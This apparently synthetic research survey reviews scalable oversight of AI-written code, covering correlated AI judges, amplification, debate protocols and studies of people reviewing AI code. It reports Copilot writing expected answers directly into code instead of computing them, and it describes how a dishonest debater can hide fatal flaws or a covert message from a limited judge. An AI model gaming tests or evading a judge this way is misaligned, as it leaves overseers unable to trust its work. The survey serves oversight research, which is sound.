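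Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, and the panel scored within a fraction of a point of its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), however, 21 AI judges of product data together beat every individual judge, even though their votes amounted to only about 2.6 independent ones.

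The overlap may also increase as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. That is a problem for a scheme whose later stages use stronger models. Leike and colleagues even allow all the agents to be copies of one model.

None of these tests involved code. *X-Coder* (2026) used votes among AI-written solutions to determine the correct outputs for programming tests. A vote among four solutions from one model gave the right output 89.9% of the time, and a vote among two solutions from each of two models gave it 92.6% of the time. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) notes that none of the papers it discusses directly measured whether an AI reviewer misses the flaws that an AI author introduces.

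In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviews of 30 AI-written code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study was small, and Song excluded one run because its records were unreliable.

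The clinic owner would probably benefit from a tester built on a different model from the one that wrote the page. But multiplying the two models' error rates would not give a reliable estimate of how often both fail.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a closely related method called iterated amplification. A person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of an AI model answer them, and the person combines the answers. If this team does somewhat better than the model alone, the model can be trained to give the team's answers directly. Copies of the improved model then replace the old ones in the team, and the cycle repeats. Ideally, the final model approximates what a huge team of copies of the person would have produced.

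Leike and colleagues describe their method, recursive reward modelling, as a form of iterated amplification that trains with reward models instead of imitation. To build a booking page by amplification, a person would divide the job, asking which records the page needs, who may see each one and how patients should log in. In recursive reward modelling, the agent can build the page in any way, and only the evaluation is split. This helps with work that is hard to divide but easier to inspect in parts, such as a novel.

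Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems. In one, the model is given a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after k shuffles. The question splits easily, because applying the answer for ten shuffles twice gives the answer for twenty. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. At each new level of difficulty, the team was slightly less accurate than the model had been one level below, because it needed several of the model's answers to be right at once. Errors therefore built up a little, but not enough to stop the learning.

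In these tests, a short program split up the tasks. As Christiano and colleagues say, the results therefore don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

### Judgements that may not split

Both methods could fail if some judgements can't be divided. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano's list of things that might defeat his approach includes the worry that important parts of thinking are too big to break up. Critics grant that assembly lines and markets divide some problems very well, but they argue that oversight would require dividing every problem and subproblem, and that a single part nobody can divide might ruin the result.

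Some judgements about software are hard to divide among helpers. A helper that sees one part of a program at a time will miss every clash between parts. Having helpers check each of the 4,950 pairs of parts in a 100-part program would catch clashes between two parts, but it would also produce many more reports that could be wrong. It would still miss a problem that only appears when three or four parts interact. Judging whether the overall design will be easy to change next year seems even harder to divide.

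The main reply is that splitting a task only has to help a little. Christiano and colleagues argue that if ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy, their answers are still a useful training signal. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to split into parts that can be done at the same time. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Helpers can estimate the costs, forecast ridership and look for groups that each design would serve badly. A person then weighs the answers, which takes value judgements that no subquestion settles. The researchers also argue that human organisations often do far better than individuals, despite office politics that copies of a model wouldn't have.

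One could also give the whole task to one helper and let it form an overall judgement. That avoids the splitting problem, but it brings back the original difficulty of having to trust a judgement the person can't check.

*Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* raises a different problem. Even when a task divides perfectly, a system made of trustworthy parts may not be trustworthy. If a thousand people each do a few lines of arithmetic for a powerful optimisation algorithm, none of them can tell whether the algorithm is being used for good or evil. The booking page shows the same problem on a small scale, without anyone intending harm, since a helper asked about any single line could truthfully report no fault.

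The reply about helping a little is convincing for training, where a small improvement in each round can add up. It is less convincing for the owner, who makes one decision about one page and needs the helpers to catch the actual flaw in it.

### Recursive training in practice

DeepSeek's work on mathematical proofs may be the closest thing to recursive reward modelling in the training of a large model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs as sound, slightly flawed or fatally flawed. They then trained a verifier model to list each proof's flaws and predict the experts' score. The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score even if it invented the flaws, so the experts also scored its reports, and a "meta-verifier" learned from those scores to check whether the reported flaws were real. The researchers then used the verifier's scores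 as the reward for a model that writes proofs.

As the proofs got harder to check, the team ran the verifier many times on each one and had the meta-verifier check every report of a flaw. A proof got a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of these reports, and full marks if it confirmed none. The team sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic scores replaced human ones entirely. Experts graded the final model's proofs and found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

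This is good evidence that helpers can take over most of the evaluation without ruining the result, because people checked the final proofs. But if the verifier missed a flaw on every run, the proof would get full marks and training would encourage the flaw. The proof writer started each round as a copy of the verifier, so the two were more likely to share blind spots. A proof is also easier to check than a booking page, because everything a checker needs is in the problem and the proof.

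*Critique-RL* (2025) trained AI critics first to tell right answers from wrong ones, and then to give useful feedback. This produced better critics than rewarding them only for whether another model's revised answers were correct, which did not produce good ones. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that a strong model can improve by learning from a weaker model's criticism, which suggests that a helper doesn't need to be able to solve or judge the whole task.

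### Criticising the critics

People can also evaluate an evaluation instead of splitting it into parts. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. Some of their 32 participants answered exam questions. Others critiqued two of these answers by comparing them and giving their own answer, and a third group critiqued two of those critiques in the same way. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the first answers to 83% for the critiques and 91% for the critiques of critiques.

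Much of that gain came from the extra work. A majority vote among first answers, using about the same total effort as a critique of critiques, reached 82%. The recursive structure itself added about nine points in mathematics and only about two on civil service exam questions.

The results were less clear when people judged AI output. On harder mathematics questions, participants working alone got 44% right, while the AI model Qwen2.5-72B got 63%. Participants who read the model's answers got 69%, and those who also read its critiques got 70%. With one more level of critique, the score fell to 66%, a difference of only three questions out of 64. Participants who saw the model's output were more accurate than the model, but nearly all of the improvement came from reading its answers.

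Wen and colleagues also had AI models criticise their own answers, which worked poorly with the models they tried. Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 56% of the time when exactly one of two answers was right, and 1% of the time when both were wrong.

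## Theory: debate between AI systems before a limited judge

A tester that reports no holes in the booking page may have missed one. Adding a second AI system that gains by proving the first one wrong can make this less likely. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge.

Both systems see a question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The system that the judge thinks made the most useful true statements wins, and the other loses. Developers can train both sides by having copies of a model play against each other, as AlphaZero did to learn the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether one of AlphaZero's moves is good, but can see who has the higher score when the game ends.

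Irving and colleagues give the example of someone choosing a holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears a full comparison of beaches, prices and weather. But if both sides argue as well as they can, the one line of argument the judge hears is evidence about the others, because either side would have used a better argument if it had one.

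*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* applies debate to a pull request. The system that wrote the code defends it, and a critic claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The defender traces through the function to show the value is right. The critic disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge then only has to look up the version number, without needing to understand the pull request.

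A debate about the booking page could be even shorter. The critic claims that a patient can open somebody else's appointment, number 1041. The defender replies that a central check blocks such requests, and the critic gives the owner an address to type. The owner can't judge the claim about the central check but can see a stranger's name on the screen. The pull request debate would have suited this owner less, because it ended with a version number the owner probably couldn't look up.

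All of this depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

### How much a limited judge could decide

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only questions it can work out itself. If one system proposes an answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the form of the questions the judge can settle, as each layer of helpers does in recursive reward modelling.

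If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, a debate with perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose the defender states how many primes are below a billion. The judge can't count them, so the defender also states how many are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the critic picks that half. The defender splits it again, and after about 30 rounds the dispute is about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number.

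Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain why the second system matters in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Computer scientists have long known that a single all-powerful system can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, even if the judge doesn't trust it. But that method needs an exact mathematical definition of the problem, so it fails when some steps depend on a black box, such as a person's judgement of whether a contract clause is fair. Debate still works because the two systems can narrow their dispute to one such judgement and ask a person to make it.

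The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the primes example, the critic has to know which half contains the wrong count, and finding out could take as much work as counting. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that can arise when debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could tell which step was wrong. The honest debater could only reply that each step had a small chance of being false. Barnes and Christiano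 call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one, round after round, could factor the number. No known method can factor it in a reasonable time.

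A judge might well distrust that particular argument, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that it would defeat debate in practice. They were more worried by the physics debates, because they could find no feature that separated the obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and one wrong step could ruin them too. Less than half of one honest argument already ran to about 30 steps, and the two sides' confidence in any final step differed by no more than about four percentage points. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

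They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search thoroughly, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make the conclusion wrong. They believed that many important decisions rest on arguments of neither kind. Experts are often justifiably confident in something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A senior engineer's sense that a design will be hard to maintain may be an example.

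Software has one advantage here, because a failing input settles the dispute even if the critic can't find the faulty line. Obfuscation is still a problem when the critic has good reason to suspect a fault but can't produce a failing input, as with a crash that happens once a month under heavy load.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid hidden flaws by making the defender write out every step in advance. The critic then disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. They call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the basic version, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument gets.

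The method also allows questions on which people disagree. Suppose a system is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves one out as badly designed. It must state how likely people are to agree, say 75%. If the critic objects, the organisers ask a group of raters, and the defender wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. This works well when small shifts in people's judgements can change the final conclusion only slightly. If a small shift can change the result by K times its own size, the number of judgements needed grows roughly with K².

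The main drawback is the length of the written argument. For a pull request, the defender would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. A coding agent can produce text easily, so this may be feasible for a small program, but it is much less practical for a system with millions of lines. Writing everything out also gives up the main advantage of the original proposal, which let the debaters skip most of the argument.

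Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate after training, but without human judges. The user would accept the defender's work unless the critic pointed out a flaw. That would suit the clinic owner, who has no raters, but the owner would again be relying on a critic's failure to find a flaw.

### Doubt instead of accusation

Prover-estimator debate, published in 2025, restores the shortcut by having the critic estimate the probability that each sub-claim is true, instead of saying which one is false. The defender still breaks a claim into sub-claims. After the critic gives its estimates, the defender picks a sub-claim whose probability it disputes and states whether the figure is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that sub-claim, and in the last round a human judges the defender's claim.

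Suppose the defender offers 100 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Under the original rules, a critic that guessed would be right one time in 100. Under the revised rules, the critic can instead give every sub-claim a 99% chance of being true. The defender, also guessing, will probably pick a true sub-claim, and the critic's estimate for it will be off by only one percentage point. The defender's reward depends on the size of the critic's error, so it now gains very little by hiding a flaw from both sides.

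An honest defender can also lose when it is right, because a critic can defeat a delicate argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. To win reliably, the defender needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion wouldn't change much if the probabilities of its sub-claims shifted slightly. An honest critic can still beat false arguments on average, so the protocol fails by rejecting good work rather than by accepting bad work. For a pull request, a stable argument might be a large set of overlapping tests, none of which has to be conclusive by itself.

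The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a judge may still get any particular one wrong. The critic's best strategy depends on the defender's, which could make training harder. The proof's bound on the critic's computation grows very fast with the number of sub-claims at each step. For q sub-claims, the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is ten. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers traced to their definition of stability and have since corrected.

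### Catching a lie by random sampling

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. The defender breaks the claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. The critic can either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the defender loses at once, or pick a sub-claim at random, which the defender must then break down in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the last sub-claim.

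The main example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender names 66 of them, or two thirds, as supporting it. If the overall claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that doesn't know which of these sub-claims are false can therefore pick one at random and have at least a one in four chance of picking a false one.

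The defender then has to justify that false sub-claim with a further set, and the same reasoning applies. With three levels, the critic catches the lie with probability at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64, in each run of the debate. The chance that the critic misses it in all of 191 independent runs is at most (63/64)^191, or just under 5%. So 191 runs are enough for a 95% chance of catching the lie, although the full argument has 99³, or 970,299, sub-claims at the bottom level.

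If the defender states that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one false sub-claim is enough to overturn the majority. A random pick among the 50 finds it only 2% of the time, and the critic would have to check all 50 to be certain of finding it. The table compares these two cases with a claim that needs all its sub-claims to be true, assuming the same pattern at all three levels.

| What the defender states | Worst-case chance of finding a false sub-claim in one pick | Worst-case chance per run with three levels | Runs for a 95% chance of catching a lie |
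| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 | 191 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 1 in 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 374,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are needed | 1 in 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

In the last row, random sampling takes about three times as many runs as there are sub-claims at the bottom level, so checking each sub-claim once would be quicker. Li and colleagues' protocol instead lets the critic object that the argument is too sensitive, and the defender loses whether or not the claim is true.

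The key number, which Li and colleagues call ρ, is 4 in the first row, 50 in the second and 99 in the third. With d levels, a lie is exposed at least once in every ρ^d runs on average. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only query. Classical proof methods avoid such limits by using the exact definition of each step, but nobody can write out a definition of human judgement.

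The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Its guarantee applies to each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. The critic also only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, and doesn't have to tell the true ones from the false ones.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which is truthful, and that this may not be realistic. They show that a judge can instead use spot checks on a single untrusted system, provided the result would hold even if a small share of the answers were wrong. They think this condition is natural where people supply the answers, since a conclusion that one mistaken person could overturn isn't worth much. They also cite a proof that no method of this kind can work in general for results that depend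 on every answer being right, because the judge would have to check every answer.

### The booking page is a hard case

None of these papers discusses access control, so applying their results to the clinic is an inference. The owner wants to know that no request leaks a record. This claim holds only if it holds for every kind of request, so it belongs in the last row of the table. Li and colleagues show that a claim with n parts that must all hold has a ρ of n, the highest possible for any way of combining n parts.

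Random sampling would still easily find the original flaw, because the server doesn't check anyone's permissions. Of the 600,000 pairs of patient and appointment, about 598,000 involve somebody else's appointment, and every one of those would show the leak. Sampling works worst on a page that is nearly right. Suppose the server handles 99 kinds of request and checks permissions on all of them except the link in reminder emails. A critic that picks a kind of request at random finds that flaw about 1% of the time.

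A critic that can find the flaw directly doesn't need to sample. If it has learned that programmers often forget to protect links in emails, it can go directly to that link, and the owner can confirm the leak in one step. So for claims like this one, the usefulness of debate depends mostly on how good the critic is at finding flaws. Training the critic to win should improve that skill, but the debate format doesn't replace it. If the critic finds nothing, the owner still faces the earlier question of how far to trust a search that found nothing. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the defender would lose for making such a sensitive claim, so the owner could never get a verdict that the page is safe.

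Many other claims about software are less sensitive. Whether patients find the new calendar easier to use, or whether the page usually loads within a second, depends on many pieces of evidence, so a few errors wouldn't change the answer. Random checks should work well for these claims.

For delicate claims, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that the debaters supply machine-checked proofs of mathematical sub-claims and debate the rest. The rule about who may open which appointment is precise enough for a proof that the software follows it. The owner would still need to know whether the formal rule matches the intended one, and this might be a good subject for debate because it depends on what the owner wants.

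### True statements that steer the judge

The proofs so far are about whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider what else the judge comes to believe during the debate. In their example, a debater that must show that a bridge is unsafe can do so honestly while choosing evidence that hints that poor maintenance was to blame, though nobody asked about the cause. Similarly, a critic proving that the booking page leaks records could choose evidence that makes the clinic's hosting company look careless, and the owner might switch hosts for no good reason.

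They analyse this in doubly-efficient debate, where the defender reports a probability at each step. A defender can tilt every report slightly in a direction that depends on the hidden message. A small enough tilt hardly affects the chance of winning, but the information about the message builds up with the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the critic challenge the average error over a run of recent rounds. Checking a run of 100 rounds can expose a steady tilt about ten times smaller than checking one round can, but it gives the judge more work.

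This result measures how much information the record of a debate contains. It doesn't show that a person reading the record would notice the hint or act on it, so it identifies a gap in the guarantees rather than a known harm.

### Judges who make mistakes

Doubly-efficient debate allows for disagreement among people, but it treats their typical answer as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions, as raters would be if they judged the booking page by its screens.

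A person can also know what to check but make mistakes when checking it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study this problem in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, where a person questions a single AI system. The person accepts a claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after one failure. More checks make the person less likely to accept a false claim, but each one is another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

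Suppose a reviewer wrongly fails 2% of checks that should pass and makes no other errors. For the claim about 66 of 99 papers, with a single level, 11 random checks reduce the chance of accepting a lie to about 4%. A true claim passes all of them 80% of the time. If all 99 sub-claims must hold and the reviewer checks each one once, a true claim passes only about 14% of the time. Repeating any failed check would correct most of these errors. Repeating a check is easy on the booking page, where the owner can type the address again, but harder when it means rereading 200 lines of code.

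Zhang and colleagues also find conditions under which several small checks are more reliable than one large check requiring the same total effort, because people make fewer mistakes on easier tasks. Each small check has to be easy enough to make up for the extra chances of a mistake that come with doing several. In their worked example, which checks a product of two matrices, they assume how demanding each task is rather than measuring it.

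### Whether debaters can learn to win honestly

A proof that an honest debater can win doesn't show that training will produce one. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that the theory largely leaves out this question. They also doubt that AI's main advantage over people will be computing power. An AI system that seems to solve impossibly hard problems has more likely learned something about the cases that come up in practice. This seems right for the clinic, whose owner could have built the page with a few years' experience of web development, but not just with unlimited time to calculate.

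Lechner and colleagues model debaters that face a series of questions without knowing in advance which arguments will persuade the judge. After each debate, they learn the verdict but never the correct answer. In one problem, two opposed debaters, each following a strategy that is optimal by a standard measure, can give the wrong answer half the time, however long the series is. Two debaters that cooperate to learn what the judge knows make at most one mistake. The example is artificial, and the model leaves out the possibility that cooperating systems mislead the judge together. Still, it shows that rewarding each debater for beating the other isn't always the best way to teach either debater the truth.

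Mistakes by the judge do more damage in debate than in ordinary machine learning. In standard online learning, a learner that receives k wrong labels can limit its own mistakes to roughly k, plus an amount that becomes small relative to k as k grows. Lechner and colleagues find debate problems where the number of mistakes grows with k × d, where d is the number that the best deterministic learner would make with a perfect judge. In another of their examples, cooperating debaters with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face. If the judge gets k debates wrong, they make at least 1.5k mistakes on average. On problems like these, if raters misjudged one in 50 debates about code, the coding agent they trained could be wrong more often than that, however long training continued.

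## Experiments with people who judge AI-written code

The experiment closest to the clinic owner's situation involved data analysis instead of websites. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked marketing and sales professionals to judge analyses produced by AI-written code. The participants had no professional experience of programming or data science, but had degrees and used marketing data in their work. Of 26 such professionals, 18 said they already used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data every day or every week.

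### Eight analyses of television sales

The AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, received 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from a made-up television company. It wrote and ran code for eight tasks, such as choosing a model to predict sales, and then explained its methods and results in plain language. Participants read the explanations but never saw the code. The researchers checked each explanation against the code and corrected it where necessary, so participants had a more reliable account than a real user would get.

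Every analysis had at least one flaw in its approach. For example, one task was to calculate how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tried only $1,000.

Virk and Liu did a lot to make participants suspicious. In a highlighted note on each task, they warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

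Even so, the ten people in the first survey caught no flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They weren't helpless, though. Of the 79 flaws they reported, 72% involved data science, in which none of them had worked. (Some of their other criticisms were wrong. One manager thought the AI should have used more data for testing its model than for training it.)

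Virk and Liu conclude that people have trouble applying what they know in an unfamiliar technical setting. For example, people who work in marketing know that holidays affect sales, but most participants didn't notice that the AI had ignored holidays when it explained sudden peaks. Lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain why participants missed the flaws, because many could be spotted without it. The warnings and the bonus also make blind trust in the AI an unlikely explanation.

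### Why missing steps are hard to notice

Participants noticed mistakes in what the AI had done more often than things it had left out. The holidays are one example. In another task, the AI had to add variables that would help predict sales, and no participant named one it had missed.

The likely reason is that a stated mistake gives the reader something to react to. Someone who reads that the AI tested a price of $1,000 can compare that price with the range in the task. If the explanation never mentions holidays, the reader has to think of them unprompted while reading about something else. The flaw in the clinic's booking page is also an omission. An explanation that the server "finds the appointment by its number and displays it" would be completely accurate, so the owner would find nothing in it to object to.

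Virk and Liu tested two ways to help readers. They suspected that the AI's decisions were hard to spot in a paragraph, so they rewrote the explanations as separate steps. They also suspected that readers couldn't imagine the AI deciding differently, so they listed two alternatives for each decision. In a second survey, 18 new participants each judged four analyses in the step format and four that also listed alternatives.

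The step format clearly helped with only one flaw, the untested price range. Eight of nine people who saw the step format noticed it, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When the explanation also listed alternatives, four of nine noticed it.

On other tasks, the alternatives had mixed effects. On four, people who saw them found the most flaws, but these flaws had little to do with the alternatives, which perhaps just made people think harder. On three, people found more flaws without the alternatives, even though one of those tasks had an alternative that was directly relevant to a flaw. In that task, the AI had reported that its sales model had a "mean squared error" of about 134 million, which most readers can't interpret, and the alternatives included a measure that runs from 0% to 100%. Two participants commented that the alternatives were too technical.

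Alternatives may be a poor remedy for omissions in any case, because they are attached to decisions the AI described and won't necessarily reveal a step it never considered.

### What samples of nine or ten can show

These samples are too small to tell which format is best. If the step format made no difference, a gap at least as large as eight of nine versus five of ten would still occur by chance about one time in seven. This flaw also showed the clearest improvement out of many, which makes luck more plausible.

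The samples are large enough to support the main finding, that people like these do not reliably catch even a fairly obvious flaw from a paragraph of explanation. If 90% of such professionals could spot the untested price range, the chance that five or fewer out of ten would do so is about one in 600. But other professionals might still be able to spot a flaw that all ten missed. If a quarter of all such professionals could spot it, a group of ten would still miss it about 6% of the time.

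Virk and Liu accept that people might find more errors in their own work than in the data of a made-up company. The clinic owner's knowledge of the clinic should help with questions about who needs to see what, but it would help less if the explanation left those questions out.

### Showing results instead of methods

Many participants wanted graphs and concrete results rather than descriptions of statistical methods. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". Earlier experiments that Virk and Liu summarise suggest this preference is sensible. People with some programming experience could understand and fix AI-written code from plain-language explanations, especially when the explanations clarified jargon and showed what the code did as it ran. In spreadsheets, splitting AI-written code into extra columns that showed intermediate results helped people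 diagnose errors. For example, if a formula calculates an order's total, separate columns for the price, discount and tax would let a shopkeeper spot the row with the wrong discount.

The equivalent for the clinic might be a table of who can open which records, made by logging in as different users and trying to open each one. The owner would see the missing check as "any patient" next to "all appointments" and could object immediately. However, a result about spreadsheet columns may not carry over to access rules.

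Explanations can also do harm. Virk and Liu cite research in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations were wrong. Their own surveys couldn't show this effect, since the researchers had corrected every explanation.

### Programmers who can read the code

Programmers can read the code itself as well as the explanation, but they also miss what the code leaves out. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, a set of short programming tasks that involved security. Of these, 33 had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the web. The table shows how many wrote secure answers to the five tasks the researchers analysed.

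| Task | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

The groups were small, so the 3% is one person, and the 21% who did the same task without the assistant is three people. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the difference between the groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

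The folder task shows how insecure code can look finished. The program had to refuse any file outside a folder called "/safedir", but the assistant often produced code that checked only whether the file's path started with that name. In a path, ".." means "go up one folder", so "/safedir/../payroll" passes the check but leads outside the folder. Every ordinary request still works, as with the booking page. One participant asked the assistant to add the restriction, got code of this kind and accepted it.

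On every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. Within the assistant group, people with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than people with secure ones did, with average ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 on the folder task. One participant tested the assistant's code for signing messages and submitted it after it passed, although it was insecure. Among secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had written, which suggests that participants had to know what to change.

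More recent results give less reason to worry about the assistant, but no less reason to worry about the people using it. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 professional freelance developers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, which was running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to make an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account with the user's permission.

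With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers produced a working Gmail program, the harder of the two tasks, averaging 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 averaging 62 minutes without it. But no program on either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. For example, none of the encrypted connections checked that the digital certificate belonged to the intended server, so an attacker could have posed as that server.

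Few developers realised this. They disagreed that they had solved the task securely in only three cases when they used Copilot and eight when they didn't. Developers were overconfident in both groups, and the difference between the two figures was not statistically significant, so this experiment doesn't confirm that an assistant makes people overconfident.

Only two of the 44 deliberately raised security with Copilot. Mousavi and colleagues later took 38 of the saved conversations and added a general request to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". Copilot then fixed 13 of the 14 connections that used or allowed an outdated protocol, but only 42% of the missing certificate checks. It neither added nor mentioned three protections that all the Gmail programs lacked. The same request would be well worth making for the clinic owner, who wouldn't need any expertise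 to make it. But the owner couldn't treat the reply as a complete list of problems, because Copilot overlooked some missing steps.

### Telling people that an AI wrote the code

Telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code might help them look in the right places, if they expect different mistakes from an AI. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 participants, mostly students, three small Java programs with faulty code written by Copilot, and told half of them where the code came from. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 never realised that an AI had written it.

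The informed group fixed 58% of the bugs and the other group 45%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Informed participants also reported more effort, and eye tracking showed that they spent less time on the instructions. They still failed to fix about four bugs in ten, although their only task was to validate and repair the code and some of the bugs were bizarre. Copilot had given lions feathers in a zoo management program, and in another program it had written the expected answers to the examples directly into the code instead of calculating them.

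Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, separated the effect of an AI label from the quality of the code. They asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four Python files containing planted faults. People had written all of the original code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

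An eye tracker recorded how long reviewers' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest careful, line-by-line reading. The label made reviewers look longer, by about 15 seconds (60%) on one 25-line passage, but the length of the jumps didn't change. Many reviewers said they read the labelled code more thoroughly, so reviewers' accounts of their own checking may not match what they do.

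Khojah and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers found the planted faults. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs, so the extra time may have been useful. However, in the 2026 experiment with 385 developers described earlier, a label had no statistically supported effect on whether people accepted a revision. Tang and colleagues found a benefit in a small group of students repairing code, but it's unclear whether this extends to professionals who only approve or reject code.

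How reviewers use the label also depends on what they expect from AI. Those who trusted AI more looked for poor style and inconsistency, while those who trusted it less looked for faulty logic. One game developer assumed that a human had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but was suspicious of such code from an AI.

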